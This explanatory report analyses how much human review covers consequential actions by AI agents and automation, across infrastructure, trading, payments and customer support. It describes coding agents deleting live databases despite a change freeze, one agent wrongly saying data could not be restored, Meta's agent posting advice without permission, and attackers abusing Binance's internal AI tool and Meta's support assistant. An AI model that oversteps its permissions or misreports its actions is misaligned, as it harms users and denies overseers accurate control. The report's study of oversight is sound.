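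In July 2025, Replit's coding agent wiped a live database with records of more than 1,200 executives, Fortune (2025) reports. The entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing the agent and had declared a freeze on all changes, but the freeze did not block the agent's commands. The agent had access to the live database while doing development work. After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that restoring the data would not work, but he restored it. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones and building a mode in which the agent can only plan.

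In both the Replit and PocketOS cases, the agent wrote an apology listing the rules it had broken. These apologies are poor evidence of why the agents acted as they did, since a model can write a plausible explanation without any record of what caused its behaviour. Replit's agent was also wrong about whether the data could be recovered. Logs of the commands and credentials are more reliable.

All three agents were coding agents that could reach live systems, not the operations agents that cloud providers sell, so the approval steps in those products would not have applied to them. A company that sets its operations agent to ask for approval every time may still be exposed if a coding agent can find a powerful token on a developer's laptop. AWS's ban on deletions would have stopped all three if it had applied to them.

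The recoveries also depended partly on luck, since Grigorev and Crane both believed for a time that the data might be permanently lost. Antipov (2026), in the Russian-language *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, describes a July 2026 case in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a live environment for a test one and destroyed its database. Backups restored only part of the data.

In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, the security company Cyera counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker. Cyera sells protection against this kind of damage, and its count doesn't show how often a command causes harm. The detailed accounts probably also overrepresent small companies whose founders write about their mistakes.

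### Why one command can outweigh thousands of refunds

A single command that deletes a shop's database can affect every customer, while a wrong refund affects only one. Suppose the imaginary refund desk gets 2% of its 2,000 daily refunds wrong, at $40 each, for a total of $1,600 a day. If the shop normally sells $50,000 of goods a day and the deletion stops sales for 24 hours, the lost sales are about equal to the cost of the desk's mistakes over 31 days, or 62,000 refunds. This estimate leaves out customers who would come back to buy later, which would reduce the loss, and the cost of rebuilding the records, which would increase it.

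High review coverage can therefore be misleading in this setting. If people review 999 of 1,000 consequential actions and the remaining one deletes the database, coverage is 99.9%, but nobody reviewed the action that did most of the harm. Deleting a database can also delete the backups needed to restore it, as happened at PocketOS and on Grigorev's platform.

A single approval can also cover many destructive commands. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to remove systems that a team no longer uses, and the agent deletes 24, four of which customers still rely on. All 24 deletions count as consequential. The number of reviews and their coverage depend on what the engineer saw beforehand:

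| What the engineer approved | Approvals in the log | Deletions the engineer could judge | Actions per review | Review coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Clean up the unused systems", with no list | 1 | 0 | Undefined (24 if the approval counts) | 0% |
| One list naming all 24 | 1 | 24 | 24 | 100% |
| Each deletion separately | 24 | 24 | 1 | 100% |

The log records one approval whether or not the engineer saw a list, so an auditor who counts approvals cannot tell whether a session had full coverage or none. Grigorev's case resembles the top row because the command he let run did not name what it would delete.

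Separate approvals give the engineer more chances to notice a mistake. If the engineer caught each harmful deletion independently at the 13.6% rate from Anthropic's experiment, they would refuse at least one of the four 44% of the time (1 − 0.864⁴). One refusal might prompt a closer look at the rest. The real gain is probably smaller, because someone who has stopped reading will approve all four. A delay before deletion, like the one Railway added, helps even when the engineer approves everything, provided someone notices the mistake in time.

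### Incidents where the agent's role is disputed

In December 2025, an interruption reportedly lasting 13 hours hit AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend. The Financial Times reported that AWS engineers had let the Kiro coding agent make changes, and that it chose to "delete and re-create the environment", as quoted in CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*.

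Amazon rejects this account and blames "user error", specifically a role with misconfigured permissions. It says the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. Amazon also says that Kiro asks for authorization by default and that the involvement of an AI tool was a coincidence.

Both accounts could be partly right, since excessive permissions would explain why a destructive action was possible, and the agent could still have chosen that action. Amazon has not published a log showing whether a person approved the destructive command. It now requires a second person's review for access to live systems, which suggests that human review had been inadequate. Amazon also disputes how far AI contributed to a series of outages on its shopping site in March 2026. Nolan reports that an internal document originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor,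 and that someone removed the reference before a meeting. Amazon says that only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it.

Conventional automation can do far more damage than the Kiro incident did. *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, the Financial Times report, compares that incident with a 15-hour AWS outage in October 2025 that took many customers' websites and apps, including ChatGPT, offline. Amazon blamed that outage on a bug in its automation software, as Engadget notes in *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

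At Meta, an agent contributed to a data exposure in March 2026 without touching the affected systems. An engineer asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague used the agent to analyse it. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, the agent posted an answer without permission. The engineer followed the advice, which exposed large amounts of company and user data to unauthorised staff for about two hours. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. It told The Guardian (2026) that nobody had mishandled user data and that a human could also have given bad advice.

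The engineer took the consequential action by changing who could see the data, so a count of the agent's own consequential actions would miss this incident. Requiring approval for the post might have helped, but only if the approver had spotted the technical error, which the engineer who followed the advice missed.

The outages of November 2026 don't belong on a list of agent incidents. Within a few weeks, failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the problems appeared to come from routine updates, security patches and other malfunctions. The US government said there was "zero" indication that the latest outages were linked or that criminals had caused them. AI may have contributed indirectly, because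 AI tools are finding many security flaws and organisations' rush to patch them can cause new faults. But people chose to install those patches, so a resulting outage would not count as an unsupervised action by an agent.

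## Trading and payments

An operations agent might run a few consequential commands in an hour, so a company can have someone approve each one. Trading software can complete more than a thousand trades in a second. People at a trading firm therefore approve a strategy and a set of limits in advance, and the software selects which orders to place.

Each filled order counts as a consequential action. Approving a trading strategy does not count as reviewing its trades, since the approver can't know which ones will follow. Suppose a strategy fills 100,000 orders a day and a risk manager checks its limits every morning. A strict count excludes the morning check because it doesn't review individual trades, so review coverage is zero and actions per review is undefined. A lenient count treats the check as one review, which gives 100,000 actions per review. Adding staff would hardly help, because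 a trader who needed five seconds to judge each trade would get through only 5,760 in eight hours, and the market would already have filled those orders.

### Three kinds of trading software

A conventional algorithm follows rules that programmers wrote and that engineers can read and test. An order router, for example, splits a customer's large order into small ones and sends them to whichever exchanges have shares available.

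A machine-learned strategy uses a statistical model trained on past market data to predict prices or choose the size and timing of orders. Its developers can test it on historical data, but they can't be sure how it will behave in a market unlike any in that data.

An agent built on a language model can read the news, form a plan and call an exchange's trading tools. Each step typically takes seconds, so it can't compete with the fastest trading firms. But it can do a wider range of things, such as moving money between accounts or trading something it has never traded before.

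Ordinary volume figures don't show what kind of program chose each trade, so it is hard to say how much each kind trades in 2026. A commonly quoted estimate puts high-frequency trading at about half of US share volume, but that category is defined by speed, and a fast firm can use fixed rules, learned models or both. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the broker Knight Capital handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares in 2011 and 2012, and one of its order routers, a conventional system, handled 1% or more.

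The evidence on language-model agents is mostly about their access to trading. Trust Wallet, which makes software for holding cryptocurrency, released a kit in March 2026 that lets agents carry out real transactions under rules the user sets, according to OECD's *Trust Wallet Launches AI Agent Kit for Autonomous Crypto Transactions* (2026). In August, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance opened customers' accounts to agents such as ChatGPT and Claude, according to OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* (2026). These launches don't show how much agents trade. Agents' share of trading is presumably small in the stock market and could be larger in cryptocurrency, where customers can easily connect their own programs to an exchange.

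Most experience with trading controls comes from conventional algorithms. Much of it should carry over to AI agents, because a size limit works the same way whatever kind of program sent the order.

### Limits in place of review

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in November 2010. It applies to brokers that can send orders directly to exchanges, whether they trade for customers or for themselves. They must have controls designed to block orders that:

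- would take a customer, or the broker as a whole, past a credit or capital threshold set in advance;
- look wrong because of their price or size, either singly or over a short period;
- appear to duplicate earlier orders.

The rule doesn't require anyone to look at individual orders. It requires brokers to review how well the controls work at least once a year, and the chief executive to certify annually that the controls comply.

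The EU's rules, in the MiFID II directive and a 2017 technical standard called RTS 6, are more detailed. They define algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer decides matters such as the timing, price or quantity of orders with little or no human intervention. This definition covers all three kinds of software. Firms must test their algorithms, limit the price and size of orders, and monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem. They also need a kill switch that can immediately cancel all their unfilled orders. A kill switch cannot reverse completed trades, and a person or a program has to trigger it.

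One EU provision requires a trading system to switch itself off after a strategy has executed a preset number of times, and to stay off until a designated member of staff turns it on again. If a firm sets that number at 10,000, someone must decide at least once every 10,000 executions whether to let the strategy continue, but this decision is not a review of the trades.

Exchanges have circuit breakers, which pause trading after a sharp price move. In the US, a one-day fall of 7% or 13% in the S&P 500 share index stops all share trading for 15 minutes during most of the session, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. Individual shares also have price bands that can trigger a five-minute pause. These measures give people time to think, but they respond to prices, not to any one firm's behaviour. A faulty program that buys some shares and sells others may lose a lot of money while the index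 hardly moves.

### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight lost more than $460 million because of an error in its order router. The router contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight moved the code that signaled to Power Peg when a customer's order was complete, and did not test the function again. In July 2012 a technician installing new code missed one of the router's eight servers. The new code reused a setting that had once activated Power Peg. Nobody checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

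When the market opened, orders with that setting reached the eighth server, where Power Peg kept sending orders to exchanges without detecting that it had already bought or sold enough. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million executions involving 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of stock it had not meant to buy. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of stock short, so it owed shares it did not own.

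Knight's staff had several chances to notice the problem. From 8:01 a.m. until the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails that named the router and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior employees saw a large position building up in one account. Their monitoring screen did not show the account's limit or send automatic warnings, and it lagged when trading was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from.

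The technology team then removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had no procedure for when staff should disconnect a faulty system from the market.

The account had a position limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected it to the software that sent orders, so exceeding the limit did not stop the orders. Another control restricted how far an order's price could be from the best price in the market, but it did not apply to certain orders that arrived before the opening, including the 212 that caused the trouble.

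The SEC order describes the failed fix and the eventual end of the orders, but does not give the total number of times staff tried to intervene. The number of executions per intervention therefore depends on an assumption:

| Human interventions counted | Number | Executions per intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Only the one that stopped the orders | 1 | 4,000,000 |
| That one and the failed fix | 2 | 2,000,000 |
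| Ten attempts in all | 10 | 400,000 |

None of these interventions was a review of particular trades, so the number of actions per review is strictly undefined. The trades averaged nearly 1,500 a second, so Knight would have needed about 7,400 people working at once to give each one five seconds of attention. Knight lost an average of $10 million a minute, so disconnecting ten minutes earlier might have saved around $100 million.

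A single earlier review could have prevented the loss. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the installation could have revealed the missed server. That check would have covered one software change, which a person can examine, rather than the 4 million trades that followed from it.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2013) described it as the agency's first enforcement action under the market access rule. No AI was involved. A language-model agent would probably trade far more slowly, but its mistakes could be more varied and harder to recognise than the same order repeated millions of times.

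### Agents with authority to spend

Shoppers and companies make far fewer payments than trading firms make trades, so a person could approve each payment. Alternatively, the person can sign a mandate that sets conditions, and the agent pays when those conditions are met. The Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025, allows both. A shopper who is present approves a specific basket and price, while one who will be away signs a mandate that might state the product, the highest acceptable price and a deadline.

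A user who approves the basket reviews that purchase, so there is one action per review. Signing the mandate may also count as a review, depending on how specific the mandate is. A mandate to buy two named concert tickets for at most $200 largely determines what the agent will buy, but a mandate to keep the office supplied with stationery does not. The signature proves that the user authorized the agent, which could help to settle a dispute, but it can't show that the user wanted a particular purchase.

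A spending cap limits the damage from bad purchases only if it covers a period of time as well as each payment. An agent with a cap of $50 per payment and no daily cap could lose $100,000 by making 2,000 payments in a day. With a daily cap, the largest possible loss is the cap multiplied by the number of days before somebody notices. A cap of $500 a day allows a loss of $3,500 if the owner checks the account weekly and about $15,000 if monthly.

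Caps on individual agents can also add up to a large total. A company with 1,000 agents that can each spend $500 a day could lose $500,000 in a day, which is why the market access rule requires a limit for the broker as a whole. In *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) report that 20,000 employees of the bank BNY are building agents on a shared platform. They warn that a single fault in such a platform, such as a template that grants too much access, would appear in every agent at once.

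Hsu, a former head of the US national bank regulator, and colleagues rank financial actions by how easily a bank can reverse them. Blocking a card or making a trade that the bank can still cancel is partly reversible, but releasing a wire transfer is not. On this scale, they consider an autonomous agent that can only read records less risky than an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval. This is a good reason to consider what an agent can do before asking how often it stops for a person. They acknowledge that sensitive data can change the ranking.

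Letting an agent spend money is riskier with cryptocurrency, because no bank can reverse a completed transfer. According to the OECD monitor's AI-generated summary, Binance's service for agents has no built-in loss limits and leaves users to control the risk through limits on subaccounts. Giving the agent a subaccount that holds $1,000 caps the loss at that amount, if the agent can't borrow against it or add money from elsewhere. A user who sets no limit could lose much more.

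### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, after using one of its internal AI tools to extend their access. The FBI blames a North Korean group, which North Korea denies. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, and Radar Digital's *Binance details US$ 6.34 billion attack and fake interview* (2026) summarise the company's preliminary report, from which the main steps were:

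| Date | What happened | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|
| June | An engineer installed a tampered copy of a common developer tool | The engineer's own action, under deception |
| September | Another engineer downloaded a coding test for a fake job interview | The engineer's own action, under deception |
| 20 October | The attackers reached two more engineers' systems and found a token for deploying software | The compromised computer and the internal AI tool |
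| 29 October | They ran a malicious script against the service that signs transfers | Stolen credentials |
| 29 October, 20:05 to 20:09 UTC | They moved 233 million units of the currency XRP out of five wallets | Access to the signing service |
| 29 October, until 23:56 UTC | They moved other currencies, including bitcoin and ether | Access to the signing service and permissions they had created with it |

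Binance detected the June infection and replaced the engineer's computer, but the attackers had already learned who else worked on the wallets.

Neither Constantin nor Radar Digital mentions a Binance employee approving the AI tool's actions, the deployment or the transfers. With stolen credentials, the attackers would not have needed such an approval unless Binance required a separate one. A human check may have existed and the attackers got past it, but the first XRP transfers took only four minutes, which would have left little time for anyone to examine them. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, published the next day, said there was no evidence that a wallet's private key had leaked. The attackers apparently didn't need a key because they could get Binance's own service to sign for them.

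The AI tool seems to have played a limited part. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that every other step used familiar methods and required no model. One of those steps exploited an overly broad deployment permission. As far as these accounts show, people directed the theft and the AI tool moved no money. The case is therefore weak evidence that agents with spending authority will misuse it, but better evidence that attackers can use a company's internal agents against it and that automated signing is dangerous when a stolen credential is enough to use it.

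Binance's emergency stop also failed to block every transfer route. The company took steps to suspend withdrawals, but the last unauthorised transfer went through almost four hours after the first. The attackers had used their access to the signing service to exploit an Ethereum feature called EIP-7702, which lets an account hand some of its powers to a program on the blockchain. These authorisations worked like standing permissions and allowed transfers outside the normal withdrawal system. Binance had to develop a special procedure to revoke them. A daily cap in the normal withdrawal system would not have limited these transfers either.

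By 3 November, Binance and others had frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the total. Freezing can partly offset the finality of cryptocurrency transfers, but it depends on outsiders acting quickly, and owners do not necessarily get the frozen money back.

### Testing whether approvals and limits are real

A bank that does ask people to approve payments needs evidence that they pay attention, since approval fatigue can make their approval a formality. Hsu and colleagues propose classifying agents using approval logs rather than the software's settings. On their scale, a tier T2 agent carries out a multi-step task while a person approves every material action and can see exactly what it will affect. A T3 agent handles the whole task and asks for help when it is uncertain. A bank that claims T2 must show that reviewers take time over approvals, and that they sometimes edit and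 sometimes reject the agent's proposals. If reviewers approve by reflex, the agent counts as T3.

These signs can be misleading. Someone who approves 200 payments in ten minutes spends about three seconds on each, which is too short to check an account number but may be enough for a familiar monthly bill. A lack of rejections may just mean that the agent made no mistakes, so Hsu and colleagues suggest that banks also plant incorrect proposals and intercept them before they take effect.

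A bank could test the reviewers on its payments desk with invoices that have the right supplier and amount but one wrong digit in the account number. If the reviewers caught all of 30 such invoices, the bank could be 95% confident that they catch at least about 90% of errors of that kind. For the bank to be equally confident of a 99% catch rate, they would have to catch about 300 in a row. The test would also reveal little about whether they would notice a convincing fake supplier.

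Limits also need testing. Under Hsu and colleagues' scheme, a bank's claim about its controls fails if a control is documented but missing from the running system. The scheme distinguishes between controls the bank only reports, controls it has tested, and controls an independent assessor has tested. The simplest test is to attempt a payment above the cap and see whether the software blocks it.

A year before the accident, Knight concluded that it complied with the market access rule. Its compliance staff had listed its controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but they never considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned, or that the monitoring screen could not block an order.

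US bank supervisors have not settled how banks should check agents. Hsu and colleagues note that the federal agencies' April 2026 guidance on managing risks from models leaves out generative and agentic AI.

### How far hard limits can stand in for review

A working limit would have helped Knight far more than extra reviewers. Its unwanted positions grew about $2.5 million a second on average, and at that pace an enforced limit of $2 million would have stopped the orders in under a second. If losses had grown in proportion to the positions, Knight would have lost about $140,000 instead of $460 million. This is a rough estimate, because the account also held other positions and losses don't grow evenly.

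Hard limits can replace review of individual trades when software can measure the potential harm before each order, for example in dollars or in orders per second. Hsu and colleagues argue that an agent working without approvals may be less dangerous than one that depends on an inattentive person, provided it works inside a boundary that has a tested way of failing safely. That seems right for fast trading, where a person could not keep up with the orders.

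Limits are a poorer substitute for human supervision when the size of an action is a poor guide to whether it is wrong, as with a small payment to a fraudster. A limit based on what a firm can afford to lose also doesn't protect other people. In 37 of the stocks Knight traded by mistake, the price moved by over 10% while Knight's trades made up more than half the volume. Some other investors got worse prices as a result.

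People still have to set the limits, and a cap does not really constrain an agent or attacker who can raise it. Human review is therefore most useful for changes to limits, new software, new payees and unusually large transfers, which are rare enough to examine properly. A trading firm that reviews all of these will still review almost none of its trades, so it should also report the largest loss its limits would allow before someone could step in.

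## Customer support and decisions about user accounts

An AI support agent mostly writes messages, and most of them change nothing. The risk comes from tools that let the agent pay a refund, cancel a contract or reset a password. An incoming message is enough to start the agent, so the customer is usually the only person present. A customer who confirms "yes, cancel my subscription" has in a sense reviewed that action, but the confirmation is no safeguard if the person typing isn't the account holder.

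### Answers and actions

If a customer asks an online shop where a parcel is, the agent looks up the order and replies. If the customer then wants the parcel sent elsewhere and the delivery fee back, the agent has to change a record and pay out money. Replies belong in a separate count from actions like these:

| Action | Why it is hard to undo | A check that suits it |
|---|---|---|
| Refund | The customer or the bank has to return the money | A ceiling per refund and per day |
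| Cancellation | The old price or booking may be gone | A delay before it takes effect |
| New password, email address or phone number | Whoever gets in can lock the owner out and read everything | Proof through a contact detail already on file |
| Promise about a price or policy | A court may make the company pay for it | Fixed wording for policies, and staff approval for exceptions |
| Suspension | Lost sales and missed messages don't come back | Stated reasons and an appeal that a person reads |

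When a chatbot makes a promise to a customer, its answer can amount to an action. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that people travelling after a death in the family could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduced fare within 90 days. The airline's policy did not allow such claims after travel. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The chatbot hadn't moved any money, so a count of refunds and account changes would not have included the error.

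### Why closed conversations are a poor count

Companies often publish the share of conversations that their software handles without staff. In February 2024, the payments company Klarna announced that its AI assistant had handled two thirds of its customer service chats, or 2.3 million conversations, in the first month. That figure is old, comes from a company promoting its own product, and is weak evidence about human supervision.

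If an agent closes 6,700 of 10,000 conversations alone, and one in ten of those involves a change to an account, the agent has taken at least 670 consequential actions without a staff member in the conversation. If the company sends every refund and password request to staff, the agent may have taken none, with all the consequential actions in the other 3,300 conversations. A single conversation can also include several actions, such as a cancellation, a refund and a change of address, and some conversations close because the customer gave up.

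A high rate of unassisted resolution can therefore occur with full human review of account actions or with none. To show how much review takes place, a company would report the number of refunds, resets and cancellations, and how many of each a person saw in time to stop or reverse them.

### Handovers, ceilings and sampled transcripts

Many support systems hand difficult cases to staff. eWEEK's *Meta Turns to AI for Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* describes small-business agents that answer routine questions about shipping and returns and pass complex ones to a person. This works when the agent or a rule identifies a case as difficult. An impostor will try to make the request look easy, and when an agent has invented a refund policy, nothing prompts it to hand the case over.

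Refund limits don't depend on the agent's judgement, but like other spending caps, they need to cover the daily total as well as each refund. If a phrase that always gets a refund spreads online, fraudsters may use up the daily total, and honest customers then have to wait for staff. Password resets have no dollar value, so the equivalent is to limit how many the agent can make per hour, but a patient attacker can stay under that limit.

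Companies can also have staff read a sample of transcripts, which is better at finding common faults than rare ones. If staff read 2% of 10,000 conversations a day, a fault that affects one conversation in 100 has an 87% chance of appearing in the sample on the first day. A fault that affects one in 1,000 reaches ten customers a day and has an 18% chance of appearing in each day's sample. On average it would take between five and six days to appear, by which time it would have reached about 55 customers, and the reader would still have to recognise the problem.

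### The Instagram account takeovers

In spring 2026, attackers used Meta's AI support assistant to take over Instagram accounts. Meta had announced the assistant in March as a way to resolve account problems (Tangermann, 2026, *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*). The attackers made their location appear to be in the account owner's region, then asked the assistant to link the account to a new email address. They could then set a new password using a reset link sent to that address.

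Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, instead blames a bug in separate code that failed to check the email address against the one on file, and maintains that the AI-assisted tool "functioned as intended". Both accounts can be true, because the assistant passed on a request that a working check in ordinary software would have refused, however persuasive the attacker was. Meta also states that attackers could not log in to accounts protected by two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, but Tangermann reports that the changed email address let them complete that step too.

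The breach began on 17 April and Meta discovered it on 31 May, according to the filing covered in Gizmodo's *Meta Says Thousands of Instagram Accounts Were Breached*. Meta counted 20,225 people affected, an average of about 460 a day over the 44 days, but calls this an upper bound because real owners may have made some of the resets. Meta switched off the tool and cancelled the outstanding reset links the day it discovered the breach, so the harm came mainly from the delay in detection. Telegram messages that Tangermann cites suggest that attackers had known of the flaw for months.

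Meta's letter does not mention any employee approving a reset. Reviewing transcripts might not have helped much, because a stranger asking to use a new email address looks just like a customer who has lost access to the old one. The reviewer would have had to compare the address with Meta's records, which is the check the software skipped.

### Whether the harm is small

The usual defence of light supervision is that each support action matters little. A wrong refund costs a few dollars, staff can correct a wrong address, and human clerks make mistakes too. Customers may also have had worse service before, so an assistant that makes some errors could easily be an improvement. In 2024, 41 US attorneys general wrote to Meta about hijacked accounts. The National Association of Attorneys General's *Policy Letter to Meta on Account Takeover* (2024) quotes the owner of a blocked business account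 who had tried every form in the help centre and received no answer.

This defence is convincing for refunds under a tested cap but much weaker for faults that repeat. The missing check at Meta left the same gap each time, so attackers could share the method and use it on thousands of accounts. Errors by separate clerks are partly independent, since a colleague may not fall for the same impostor the next day. This spreads the harm out and gives the company time to notice.

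Account recovery is also consequential because it gives access to so much else. According to This Week in Security, the attackers could reach direct messages, dates of birth and any linked accounts. NAAG's *A Bipartisan Coalition of 41 Attorneys General Call on Meta* describes the usual consequences of a takeover, such as thieves posing as the owner to defraud the owner's contacts. According to SecurityWeek's *Meta Says 20,000 Instagram Accounts Hacked via AI Tool Abuse*, the accounts reportedly taken in 2026 included those of the Obama White House, the retailer Sephora and the US Space Force's most senior enlisted member. Android Authority reports that some hijacked profiles published unauthorised posts. The same fault at an email provider could do even more damage, since people reset their other passwords through their email.

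Support actions therefore need different levels of checking. Refunds resemble small payments, where a cap can limit the loss. Identity changes are closer to the infrastructure commands that can expose or destroy a whole system, so they deserve a stricter check even though each one looks routine.

### What platforms report about automated decisions

Companies rarely publish how many support actions a person reviews, but EU law requires platforms to publish a large set of figures on a related activity, removing content and suspending accounts. Much of the software involved probably just classifies content and isn't fully an agent, but the decisions still affect users, and some people lose their income as a result.

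Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a platform that restricts a user's content or account must send the user a statement of reasons. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) lists the required contents, which include the facts the platform relied on, whether it used automated means, and how the user can seek redress. Platforms also submit these statements to the European Commission's public *DSA Transparency Database*, which shows 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over 180 days. Platforms marked 43% of them, or about 1.6 billion decisions, as fully automated.

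Most of these records have little to do with user accounts. A separate breakdown of them, also titled *DSA Transparency Database*, shows that a few marketplaces dominate the total, with Google Shopping alone removing hundreds of millions of product listings a month.

The labels are unreliable too. In *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) examined 630 million statements that eight social media platforms filed for the second half of 2025. TikTok marked 91% of its decisions as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram marked none, although Meta's own transparency reports describe extensive automation. Pinterest labelled 99% of its decisions as partially automated but reported very high levels of full automation elsewhere. X marked nearly everything as manual, yet dated almost every decision to the day the content appeared,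 which Trujillo and colleagues find implausible. For social media, at least, the true share of fully automated decisions is probably higher than the labelled share.

TikTok gives the clearest figures. In the first half of 2026, it removed about 104 million uploads in the EU, 94.1% of them without human review (Drecksler, 2026, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*). It had 3,738 moderators for the region, down from 6,354 in October 2024. If they reviewed every removal, each moderator would handle roughly 220 per working day, with about two minutes for each. People could therefore check these decisions, unlike stock exchange trades, which are too fast or too numerous. But the moderators would have no time for other work, such as handling appeals or reviewing reported posts that turn out to be harmless.

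TikTok defends its automation as accurate, reporting that 97.6% of automated decisions in the second half of 2025 were "confirmed as correct", as quoted by Social Media Today. If the same rate applied in the following half-year, about 2.3 million automated removals in the EU were wrong, or some 13,000 a day. The error rate could be higher. Worldwide, TikTok removed 175 million videos in the last quarter of 2025 and reinstated 8.4 million, or 4.8%, according to Business Cafe's *TikTok releases Q4 2025 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report*. The worldwide figures include videos that people removed, and the regions differ, so the two rates can't be compared exactly. In the same quarter, TikTok removed 148 million accounts as fake and 24 million more because it suspected the user was under 13.

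### Decisions per human review

A rough count of decisions per review depends on which decisions a person is assumed to have looked at:

| What counts as a human review | Decisions | Human reviews | Decisions per review | Review coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All platforms: every decision not marked fully automated | 3.8 billion | 2.2 billion | 1.8 | 57% |
| TikTok in the EU: every removal not made by automation alone | 104 million | 6.1 million | 17 | 6% |
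| All platforms: appeals only | 3.8 billion | 41 million | 93 | 1% |

All three rows count every restriction as a consequential action. This tends to overstate how much removals matter, because a platform can restore a video, though not the views it lost while it was down. The rows also rest on the assumption that each review covers one decision.

The top row uses the platforms' own labels and almost certainly overstates human review, because a "partially automated" decision needn't involve anyone examining the case. The bottom row uses the number of appeals in the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Users appealed 165 million decisions over about two years, or around 41 million per 180 days if they were evenly spread. Each appeal is assumed to have been reviewed by a person, because the DSA does not let platforms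 decide appeals by automated means alone. The bottom row excludes reviews by moderators before a decision took effect.

TikTok's figure of 17 is the most useful of these because it compares decisions and reviews from one company over one period. It doesn't apply directly to refunds or password resets. If a support agent acted on its own and nobody checked a sample of its actions, people would review almost none of them until customers complained.

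### Complaints as a late form of review

Platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million appealed decisions, or nearly 50 million, which is good evidence that appeals help correct errors. The affected user often knows something the company doesn't, such as that a photo is a family picture or that a payment wasn't theirs. But the 30% figure doesn't show how often all decisions are wrong or what share of errors appeals catch, because people are more likely to appeal when they think the platform is wrong, and many with a good case never appeal.

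Appeals probably leave most errors uncorrected, by a very rough estimate. If 2.4% of all 3.8 billion decisions were wrong, as TikTok's accuracy figure would imply, there would be about 91 million errors in 180 days. At a 30% success rate, 41 million appeals would correct about 12 million of them, or 13%. TikTok's rate may not hold for shopping listings, and some reversals may themselves be mistakes, so only the order of magnitude is meaningful.

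Independent review reaches far fewer cases. In the first half of 2025, out-of-court bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of those they closed. Appeals Centre Europe, in Dublin, has the largest published caseload here. It received 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, more than 12,000 of them within its scope, according to RTÉ's *Increase in complaints to Dublin-based social media appeals body*. It found the platforms wrong in over 1,700 cases (Glismann, 2026, *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren*).

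Suspended users fare worst, because in the vast majority of their cases Appeals Centre Europe does not get the content it needs to judge the decision. When a platform fails to supply that content, the Centre decides for the user by default, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). A default decision doesn't establish whether the suspension was right. The European Commission has also preliminarily found that Meta's appeals process makes it hard for users to explain themselves or provide evidence, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*. Meta denies breaking the law.

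Lawmakers nevertheless increasingly rely on complaints. EU data protection law generally forbids fully automated decisions with serious effects on a person, with three exceptions. The UK had the same rule until 2025, but now permits most such decisions by default if people can contest them and obtain human intervention, as *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) describes. This change moves human review from before the decision to after it, and the affected person has to request it.

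For support agents, that arrangement works best when the victim notices the error quickly and the company can correct it, as with a refused refund. It fails when the error benefits the customer, who is unlikely to complain about receiving too much money. It also fails when the victim doesn't know about the error, as with a leak of private messages. The owner of a hijacked account may know but be unable to log in to report it. Meta built its recovery tool for locked-out users, so these owners would have been sent to the same system that had let the attackers in. A complaint leads to human review only if an employee who can reverse the action reads it, which may never happen if another AI agent answers the complaint.

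## Research automation inside AI companies

When an agent does harm during a test inside an AI company, the people affected rarely know that the test exists, so discovery depends mostly on the company's own alerts and logs. By contrast, the owner of a hijacked account will usually notice and try to complain. In the cases OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed since July 2026, the companies took from about nine days to more than six months to learn what their agents had done.

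### Long runs without a human turn

AI companies use agents to write and run experiments, and each new model also works as an agent during its own training. In reinforcement learning, a common training method, the model attempts a very large number of tasks while software scores each attempt and reinforces whatever scored well. Before a release, companies also run evaluations, which test what the model can do. In some, the agent must hack into a target computer and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag.

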